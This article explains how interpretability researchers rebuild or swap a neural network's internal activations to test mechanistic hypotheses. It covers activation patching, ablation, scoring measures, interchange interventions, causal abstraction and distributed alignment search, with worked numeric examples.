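# Rebuilding a neural network's internal states from hypothesized parts to test mechanistic explanations

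## Activations, interventions and what rebuilding a state can test

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An account of what happens inside is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing. In one family of tests, researchers use the account to rebuild one of the network's internal states, replace the computed state with the rebuilt one as the network runs, and check whether the network's behavior stays the same or changes as the account predicts.

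### States inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer and one token position. Activations change with the input text, but the weights stay fixed after training.

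The most important activation is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is cheap to study, this vector has 768 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer then adds the outputs of two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each available position, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

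$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token encoding and $\text{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A short program can overwrite a state by pausing the run at the chosen place, replacing the vector there, and letting the later layers compute from the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one MLP output with the saved one, and looks at the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". A shift toward "Paris" means that this MLP output carried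 information about the landmark. The two prompts have the same language and grammar, so the swap doesn't change that information.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, put such experiments in the language of causal analysis. The internal state $z$ is a mediator between input and output, and its indirect effect is the change in some output measure $m$ when the experimenter sets $z$ to another value:

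$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

The "do" marks a value the experimenter imposed. If "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 logits in the normal run and by 1 after the overwrite, the indirect effect is 3 logits.

### The common recipe

In the Louvre case the network itself computed the inserted vector, on another input. A synthesized activation is one that the experimenter builds from hypothesized parts. The methods for building one differ a great deal, but the experiment around it is always much the same:

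1. State a hypothesis about what the network represents or computes at some place.
2. Derive from it the activation that should stand there on a given input.
3. Run the network up to that place and insert the derived activation.
4. Let the rest of the network run with its own weights.
5. Compare the output with the prediction, over many inputs.

The experimenter may predict that the output won't change, or that it will change in a specific way, say from "Rome" to "Paris". A prediction of no change needs a control, because if the later layers don't use the chosen place on these inputs, any inserted vector will pass, even a vector of zeros. So the experimenter also has to measure how much an uninformative replacement at the same place changes the output.

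### Parts, amounts and combination

A hypothesis about an activation makes three separate claims: which parts exist, such as a direction for color and a direction for shape; how much of each part is present for a given input; and how the parts combine, usually by addition.

Many reconstruction tests check only the parts and the rule, because they take the amounts from the real activation. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes the strengths of those directions from the activation it is rebuilding. A good rebuild is therefore evidence that the dictionary is rich enough, but not evidence that anyone could predict from a new sentence which directions will be active, which is what most people would mean by understanding them.

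Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, removed that help. They trained a sparse substitute for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The substitute had 32,768 dictionary entries, called latents, of which 32 were active at a time. An automated pipeline wrote a short explanation of each latent. A second language model, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, used the explanation and the text to predict how strongly the latent should activate, and these predictions replaced the real amounts in the sum. With the real amounts, the rewritten model predicted text about as well as a version of Pythia trained on a quarter of the training data. With every amount predicted from the explanations, it did about as well as a version trained on 10–15% of the data, which is roughly how it performs when the MLP's output is set to zero.

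The directions were the same in both conditions, so the failure lies in the amounts. A predictor that correctly labels 99% of the inactive latents still marks about 320 of them as active, ten times too many. The measured rate was around 80%, or about 6,500 false positives per token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to suppress most of these, but the rescaling also removed many correct ones. The test used short explanations and a fairly weak predictor, and better versions of either might do better. It does show that a list of parts can pass a test that written explanations of when each part occurs fail.

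The combining rule can also fail if it adds dictionary entries without regard to which ones go together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* compares how sensitive the model is to perturbations of real activations and of activations composed from dictionary entries. The composed activations behave much like real ones once the experimenters control the number of entries and how similar their directions are.

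### A four-number example

Suppose a network looks at a red square and computes the activation $h = (4, 2, 0, 1)$. A researcher proposes that it is the sum of a color part, a shape part and a remainder:

$$(4,2,0,1) = 3\,(1,1,0,0) + 1\,(1,-1,0,0) + (0,0,0,1)$$

The amounts 3 and 1 are half the sum and half the difference of the first two numbers in the real activation. Someone who knew only that the picture showed a red square could not work out the 3.

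Two networks, A and B, are identical up to this layer but differ after it. Each computes a score and outputs "red" if the score is positive and "blue" if it is negative. Network A's score is $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, which depends only on color. Network B's score is $(h_1 + h_2)/2 - 5h_4$, which also depends on the remainder.

| Inserted activation | Squared error | Score in network A | Score in network B |
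|---|---|---|---|
| Color + shape + remainder: (4, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 ("red") | −2 ("blue") |
| Color + shape: (4, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 ("red") | 3 ("red") |
| Color + remainder: (3, 3, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 ("red") | −2 ("blue") |

Leaving out the remainder doesn't change network A's answer but flips network B's, although the activation and the reconstruction error are the same in both. Leaving out the shape part produces twice the reconstruction error but changes neither answer. Network B's original answer about the picture is wrong, and a faithful explanation has to reproduce that mistake.

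The perfect score in the first row is not evidence for the hypothesis. The remainder is defined as whatever the named parts miss, so adding it back recovers the original for any list of parts. To test the hypothesis with the remainder included, the researcher has to change a part. Setting the color amount to −3 gives $(-2,-4,0,1)$, network A's score drops to −3, and the answer becomes "blue", as the hypothesis predicts.

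The choice of inputs also affects what a rebuild can test. Networks A and B give identical scores on pictures where the fourth number is zero, so no rebuild that keeps it at zero can distinguish them. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) makes the general point that, for a fixed set of candidate mechanisms, the states an experiment reaches determine, before anyone looks at an output, which mechanisms it can distinguish.

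### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

To ablate a component is to remove its information. There are three common ways. Take a component whose output is 5 on the current input, 4 on average, and 2 on some other input:

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average, 4.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value from the other input, 2.

Zeroing, averaging and resampling are different experiments. Zeroing also removes the part of the output that stays the same across inputs, which later layers may depend on. Averaging keeps that part. Resampling supplies specific but wrong information. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer values from other inputs, partly because these tend to keep the network closer to the states it normally reaches.

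A set of parts $S$ is necessary for a behavior if removing it destroys the behavior. It is sufficient if $S$ alone, with everything else neutralized, reproduces the behavior. With $M$ for a measure of performance averaged over inputs, Barez and colleagues score the two as

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

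If performance is 4 in the intact network, 1 with $S$ ablated and 3 with everything except $S$ ablated, both scores are 0.75.

Testing whether a component is necessary for a behavior and testing whether it is sufficient can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If the output requires both A and B, ablating A breaks the behavior, even though A alone cannot produce it. If either one is enough, A alone produces the behavior, but ablating A changes nothing because B still produces it. The second case occurs in language models, where some attention heads take over when an experimenter disables another head. In one study they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would have shown only about 30% of what the disabled head normally contributed.

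Researchers also use "sufficient" more loosely. They often restore one activation in a run on corrupted input and call it sufficient if the right answer returns. But an activation from a late layer already reflects the computation in earlier layers. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring a single neuron brings the answer back, even though that neuron depends on an earlier attention head. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, applies a stricter test, isolation, by zeroing every component outside the hypothesized circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

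### How to score the result

Four measures recur in this literature. "Loss" below is a language model's usual training loss (lower is better), which is the average negative log probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$ | "Mary" scores 14 and "John" 11: the difference is 3 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i P_i \ln (P_i / Q_i)$, with $P$ the original output probabilities and $Q$ the new ones | $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.6, 0.4)$: about 0.23 |
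| Loss recovered | $(L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}) / (L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}})$ | Losses of 5.0 ablated, 3.2 rebuilt and 3.0 original: 0.9 |
| Fraction of variance explained (FVE) | $1 - \mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2$, with $\hat h$ the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ the average one | Mean squared error 1 against a total variance of 20: 0.95 |

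Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measure, because components add to the residual stream and so add more or less directly to the logits. Probabilities are less consistent, since the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of measure changes conclusions. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the position where the subject's name ends appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

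KL divergence penalizes any departure from the original output, in either direction, so it also counts changes unrelated to the behavior under study. Loss recovered depends heavily on the ablation used in its formula. If the original loss is 3.0 and the rebuilt loss is 3.2, switching from an ablation with a loss of 5.0 to a harsher one with a loss of 13.0 raises the score from 0.9 to 0.98, even though the rebuild is no better. It helps to also report the increase in loss, which is 0.2 in both cases.

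### Why a close copy can behave differently

FVE is the only purely geometric measure of the four. It weights each direction by how much activations vary along it. The later layers weight directions by their learned matrices, so the two weightings may differ. In the four-number example, the remainder was the smallest part but determined the answer in network B.

In real models the mismatch can be extreme. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies language models in which a few enormous values put most of the variance of the residual stream along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, and errors in other directions barely affect its score. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the rest is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction, or 100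 times when $w_1 = 0.99$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 99.96% missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately and trained the autoencoder on the rest, the rebuilt activations did up to 44% less damage to the affected models.

Two rebuilds with equal error can preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proved this with activations of only two numbers. Two reconstructions have the same squared error and use equally few parts, but each distorts the number that the other preserves. Information can also survive in a form the network cannot use. Swapping the first and last numbers of $(4,2,0,1)$ loses no information, since anyone who knows about the swap can undo it, but network A's score falls from 3 to 1.5 because its weights still match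 the original order.

A behavioral measure avoids these problems only for the behavior it covers. Deshpande trained a standard and a new kind of autoencoder on GPT-2 small, matched for reconstruction error. On ordinary text, the new kind kept the model's output slightly closer to the original, with KL divergence 1–3% lower than with the standard kind. But on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model must choose "Mary", the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new kind. Ordinary text probably contains few sentences that require such a choice, so an average over it can improve while accuracy on these sentences falls.

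## Swapping in a variable's value from another run

The simplest way to build an activation is to copy part of it from the same network's run on another input. The network computed every number in the copied part, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how the network encodes anything. The Louvre experiment worked this way, but it showed only that one MLP output carried information about the landmark. A swap can test a more specific claim if the researcher first writes down a high-level model, which is a small algorithm proposed to explain what the network computes, and then makes the same swap in both the algorithm and the network.

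### The procedure

An interchange intervention tests whether some site $L$ in the network stores a variable $V$ of the high-level model. It uses two inputs, called the base and the source.

1. Run the network and the high-level model on the base and record their normal outputs.
2. Run both on the source. Save the network's activation at $L$ and the high-level model's value of $V$.
3. Run the network on the base again, overwrite $L$ with the saved activation, and let the later layers compute an output.
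4. Run the high-level model on the base again with $V$ set to the saved value.
5. Compare the outputs of steps 3 and 4.

$\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when $L$ takes its value from source $s$, and $\mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output under the matching swap. The pair $(b, s)$ passes if the two outputs are equal. The swap combines part of the network's state from the source with the rest from the base, and no single input might produce that combination. The test can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same answer on every ordinary input.

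### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result at some site, and then adds the third. Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). The high-level model replaces the base's sum, 1 + 2 = 3, with the source's, 4 + 5 = 9, then adds the base's third number, 3, and predicts 12. Without the swap, the answer would be 6.

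Suppose the network does output 12. It might still be adding the last two numbers first. In that case the site stores 5 + 6 = 11 on the source, and adding the base's 1 also gives 12. Changing the last number of the source from 6 to 7 separates the two hypotheses:

| What the site stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| $X + Y$ | 12 | 12 |
| $Y + Z$ | 12 | 13 |
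| $Y$ only | 9 | 9 |
| $X + Y + Z$ | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the later layers use | 6 | 6 |

So the original pair was not useless, since it rules out the last three rows. It just can't decide between the first two.

With a base $(x, y, z)$ and a source $(x', y', z')$, the $X+Y$ hypothesis predicts $x' + y' + z$ and the $Y+Z$ hypothesis predicts $x + y' + z'$. These are equal exactly when $x' - x = z' - z$. If every number is a random digit from 0 to 9, that happens for 6.7% of pairs, so a random sample will soon distinguish the hypotheses. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), for which the predictions are 14 and 12. But if an experimenter changes only the middle number between base and source, the two predictions always match. A network that stores $Y+Z$ would then get a perfect score when tested against the hypothesis that it stores $X+Y$.

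### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is the share of pairs that pass. For a set $P$ of base–source pairs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. On a sample of pairs, IIA is an estimate with a statistical error of its own.

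If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between the outputs. With different inputs, the two measures can differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the paper that proposed IIA, describes models trained with extra examples built from the high-level model's structure. Their task accuracy was consistently excellent but their IIA was very low, which means they had learned the right answers without learning to compute them in the proposed way.

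An IIA score needs to be compared with a baseline, because even a site that the later layers ignore passes whenever the high-level model predicts no change. For the $X+Y$ hypothesis, this happens for 6.7% of random digit pairs. For a yes/no variable that is "yes" half the time and always decides the answer, it happens for 50% of pairs. An IIA of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence of some connection in the addition task but no evidence in the yes/no task. Geiger and colleagues (2021) address this by singling out "impactful" pairs, for which the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output.

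A low score is also ambiguous, because the hypothesis may be wrong, or the network may store the variable at another site or along directions that each involve several neurons. In the last case, distributed alignment search can learn which directions to swap.

### The exact condition

IIA is a graded version of a stricter relation, causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines this relation for any two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A neural network $\mathcal{L}$ counts as a causal model whose variables are its neurons. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ has far fewer variables.

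An alignment map links the network to the high-level model. It assigns each high-level variable $X$ a set of neurons $\Pi_X$, with no neuron in two sets, and ignores any neurons left over. For each $X$, a function $\pi_X$ converts the values of those neurons into a value of $X$. Together, these functions define $\tau$, which converts a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, and $\omega$, which converts interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Under $\omega$, setting the neurons in $\Pi_X$ to particular values becomes setting $X$ to the value that $\pi_X$ gives for them.

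The high-level model is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, and Solve gives the complete resulting state. Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input neurons. The equation requires that intervening in the network and then abstracting the resulting state (left side) gives the same state as abstracting the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model (right side).

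For instance, suppose a network that adds three numbers has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = 2(x+y)$ and $h_2 = z$, and outputs $h_1/2 + h_2$. The alignment maps $h_1/2$ to the high-level model's stored sum, $x+y$, and $h_2$ to its third number, $z$. If we set $h_1$ to 18 on the input (1, 2, 3), $h_2$ stays at 3 and the network outputs 12. This state translates to a stored sum of 9, a third number of 3 and an output of 12. We get the same values if we first translate the intervention to "set the stored sum to 9" and then run the high-level model on the same input.

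Exact abstraction requires the equation to hold for every intervention, so a high IIA is not enough to establish it. An IIA of 0.98 might mean that 2% of swaps fail at random, or that one kind of input fails every time. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proposes a stricter graded measure, the largest error over all interventions. Both measures fit the general scheme of the 2025 theory, in which the researcher chooses how to compare two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarize the results. IIA, for example, checks whether the outputs match and takes the average.

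Matching outputs is also a weaker test than matching internal states. If overwriting the site for $x+y$ also disturbed the site for $z$, exact abstraction would fail even when the final sum was correct.

The condition also covers interventions on several variables at once, and the number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of variables. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source. Swapping both, each from its own source, gives 531,441. They set the weights of a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, then checked by computer that the equation holds in every case.

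Finally, the alignment map has to exist. In practice, researchers construct $\pi_X$ for a hidden layer by running the network on many inputs and labeling each activation with the value that the high-level model computes on the same input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activation but different high-level values. If a site stored $x+y$ rounded down to an even number, inputs beginning (1, 1) and (1, 2) would produce the same activation there, although the sums are 2 and 3. No function could recover the sum from that activation, so the abstraction would fail.

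### From voters to neural networks

The definition comes from general work on causal models. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The high-level model keeps only the winner and the vote totals of three groups of 33. The two models agree about the effect of running an advertisement, but it isn't clear what "make voter 3 vote yes" should mean in a model with only group totals. Beckers and Halpern also warn against merging variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ into their sum if two settings with the same sum can lead to different outcomes.

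They started from an earlier definition, exact transformation, and argued that it was too permissive, partly because it let the researcher choose the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states. A convenient choice could hide real differences between the models. Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, derives both translations from one grouping of the detailed variables, as in the alignment map above.

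Researchers swapped activations in language models before anyone connected the method to this theory. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In each of its 2,678 examples, the two sentences differ by one word, and one of those words is more general than the other. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the implication runs the other way. A two-step algorithm solves every example by working out which word is more general, then reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not".

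The network was BERT, a 12-layer language model. With standard training it got 2.2% of the negated examples right, and further training on such examples raised that to 90%. To find out whether it now followed the algorithm, the researchers considered 36 sites that might store the relation between the two words. They first used probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from an activation, which could read the relation at 34 of the 36 sites. But a probe can find information that plays no part in the output, so this result doesn't show which sites the network uses.

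They then used trial swaps to pick the most promising site and ran one swap there for every ordered pair of examples, about 7 million in all. In the results, they found a set of 98 examples within which every swap had the predicted effect, and further sets of 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would have been below $10^{-8}$, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But the largest set is under 4% of the data, and its examples use only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset. They concluded that BERT "at least partially" implements the algorithm, and noted that it might store the relation at different sites for different inputs, which a test of one site would miss.

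They also wrote that the method was "not yet formally grounded". The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues grounded it formally by showing that interchange interventions test for constructive abstraction. The researchers also applied the method to BERT again, on a harder inference task with words such as "every" and "some". For each candidate site, they ran a million swaps among 1,000 correctly answered examples and looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap passed in both directions. They accepted a set only if it contained at least one impactful pair. BERT had a sizeable set for almost every variable in the high-level model. An older type of network had much smaller sets, and it got only 46% of the test examples right, compared with 88% for BERT.

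The 2025 theory extended the definition so that a high-level variable can correspond to directions that run across many neurons, for example after a rotation of the activation space. The extended definition also covers other methods, including causal scrubbing, which resamples everything that is irrelevant under a hypothesis. For the older definitions, Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that, under mild conditions, every "strong" abstraction is also constructive, meaning that each high-level variable has its own cluster of detailed variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

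Beckers and Halpern required the alignment functions to be defined for every possible setting of the detailed variables, but swaps only insert values that the network computed on some input. The 2025 theory therefore leaves the functions undefined for other settings. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define the relation that the experiments test separately, as interchange abstraction, and prove that it is constructive abstraction restricted to values the network produces.

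This restriction limits what we can conclude from a perfect IIA. In the adding network above, $h_1$ is always an even number between 0 and 36 when the inputs are digits. Even if every swap succeeded, we would not know what happens when an experimenter sets $h_1$ to 7.3 or 500. An activation built from a formula or a list of features may contain values like these, so success with swaps doesn't guarantee success with built activations.

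### Finding the inputs a hypothesis explains

In practice IIA is often intermediate, and a researcher can't tell from the score alone what to fix. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed the earlier search for consistent sets into a method for finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if, for every variable in the high-level model, swaps in both directions give the predicted output. They then draw a graph with inputs as points and lines joining consistent pairs. The hypothesis holds without exception in any group whose points are all joined to one another.

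The method has four steps:

1. **Choose a task** and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly. A failed swap then counts against the explanation and not against the network's ability.
2. **Find a candidate site** for the variable with any standard search method. The remaining steps are most useful when its IIA is well above chance but well below 1.
3. **Sort the inputs into "buckets".** Run swaps between all pairs, build the graph, and pull out large groups in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. The inputs left over form the last bucket.
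4. **Train a classifier** to predict an input's bucket from its features. This shows whether the boundary holds for new inputs, and the features it relies on help to describe the boundary.

The 98% threshold prevents a few failed swaps from splitting an otherwise consistent group. Finding the largest such group exactly is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use a simple search. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, repeatedly adds whichever input leaves the group densest, and stops when no addition would keep the density at or above 98%. They remove the largest group found and, if they want more buckets, repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

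Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a logic puzzle, computing $o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ ("$o_1$ and $o_2$, or $o_3$"), where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ each represent whether two of the input tokens are the same or different. The model reached 99.7% accuracy, but we can't tell from its answers whether it uses this formula or the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$. They began with a deliberately crude high-level model containing only the final answer, $o_5$, and found a site in layer 7 with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78.

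The buckets at this site split according to $o_4 = o_1 \wedge o_2$. When $o_4$ is false, the answer is $o_3$, so a site that stores only $o_3$ looks as if it stores the answer. The score fits this explanation. If $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are independent and each is true half the time, a swap at such a site fails only when the source's $o_3$ is false and the base and source differ in $o_4$. This happens in about 19% of pairs, giving an IIA of 0.81.

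Li and colleagues then added $o_4$ to the high-level model. They found one site that stored it almost perfectly and an earlier site that stored it partially. When they sorted the inputs again at the earlier site, the inputs split according to $o_1$. The two rounds recovered the full hierarchy from the output down, and it matched the intended formula rather than the equivalent one.

In one task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list, then looks up the name there. If so, copying in the activation at the end of the question from another prompt should make the model return the name in the original list at the position the other prompt asks about. At layer 15, only 24% of input pairs were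 consistent with this hypothesis. It worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for the six in between.

Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by plotting the success rate for each position. Here it emerged from the graph without anyone specifying position in advance. The boundary also held for new inputs. Among inputs that a classifier selected by position, swaps had an IIA of 90%, and 81% of pairs were consistent in both directions. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features from inside the model reached 98% and 97%. A classifier can raise these scores by accepting fewer inputs, so interpreting them also requires knowing how many it keeps.

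**The language of a city.** Li and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city, separately from the city's country, continent and time zone. They trained a version of distributed alignment search to change the language and leave the other attributes alone. Its IIA on held-out examples was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. The two dense buckets consisted almost entirely of cities that share a language, English in one and Spanish in the other, and the IIA inside each was about 98%. Cities with other languages fell into a leftover bucket with a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the search separated language from the other attributes only by losing most of the information about language.

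The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-level model predicts that a swap between two English-speaking cities will change nothing. A part of the activation that the later layers ignore would pass that test every time, and it would also fail between languages, as this one did. The logic puzzle has the same weakness in the bucket where $o_4$ is true, because the answer there is always "true". In both tasks, the failures between buckets are the informative results. The list task avoids this weakness because its well-explained bucket mixes several positions, so many swaps inside it should change the answer. Requiring a minimum share of impactful pairs in each bucket would guard against the problem, and the 2021 study already required at least one.

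The researcher has to supply the task and a candidate site, so the method can refine a hypothesis but can't produce the initial one. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of inputs. The list task used 512 prompts, which makes about 262,000 ordered pairs. Most of the hypotheses in these experiments involved a single variable. Li and colleagues expect that with several interacting variables, small errors will add up and large consistent buckets will be harder to find.

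## Learning which part of a state to swap

The swaps so far copied whole sets of neurons, so they could succeed only if the network stored each variable in separate neurons. Training doesn't particularly favor this arrangement, because a later layer multiplies the state by a matrix and can use a weighted mix of many neurons as easily as a single one. A variable may therefore lie along a direction, which is a fixed set of weights over all the neurons, and several variables can share the same neurons if their directions differ.

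### A two-neuron example

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gets there, with a sum of 1.88, so the network is always right.

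Suppose $h_1$ stores $x_1$. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), copying $h_1$ from the source should then change the answer from "false" to "true". But the swap gives the state (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, and the answer stays "false" because $h_2$ also stores part of $x_1$.

The weights rotate the input by 20°. Along the direction $d = (0.94, 0.34)$, the state's coordinate is exactly $x_1$. Swapping that coordinate changes the base state from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The new entries sum to 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The network therefore stores its two inputs separately, but a neuron-by-neuron test would not have shown this.

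### Distributed alignment search

Let $P$ be a matrix whose columns are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the base and source states at some site. The edit that swaps only those directions is

$$h_b \;\to\; h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

$P^\top$ measures how far the two states differ along each direction, and $P$ turns those differences back into a change in the neurons. Activity perpendicular to the directions keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the state as one block of directions per variable, plus a block of activity that the behavior doesn't depend on.

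Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $P$:

1. Choose a site and a number of directions $k$.
2. For many base–source pairs, swap the variable in the high-level model and record its output $y$.
3. Run the network on each base with the edit above, and compute the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the edited network gives to $y$.
4. Adjust $P$ by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the network's own weights alone.
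5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that played no part in training.

The last step matters because $P$ has many adjustable numbers, 768 for a single direction in GPT-2 small. Researchers also tend to try several sites and several values of $k$. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, describes training a separate alignment for each size and keeping the best. Choosing the best by its test score would inflate that score, so *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses three separate sets of pairs for fitting, choosing and testing.

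Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. DAS found directions for the two intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%. It also reached 100% for the relation between two words on the sentence pairs from the earlier BERT study, with a language model that solved the task perfectly. But Geiger and colleagues could split the directions for "one word is more general than the other" into a representation of each word. Because the site held both words, later layers could still compute the relation from them. So a perfect IIA for a relation doesn't show that the network has already computed it at that site. The directions in the object task did not split this way.

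### Larger models and benchmarks

Trying every value of $k$ is slow in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the boundary between swapped and unswapped directions learnable too, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether an amount fell within a price range, and Alpaca was correct 85% of the time.

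Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task. One checks the amount against the lower bound and another checks it against each bound separately. IIA for these two reached at least 85%. The other two, one using the midpoint of the range and one treating the range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%. Random directions scored about 50% for the first pair and 60% for the second, so the gap between the pairs is wider when measured relative to these baselines.

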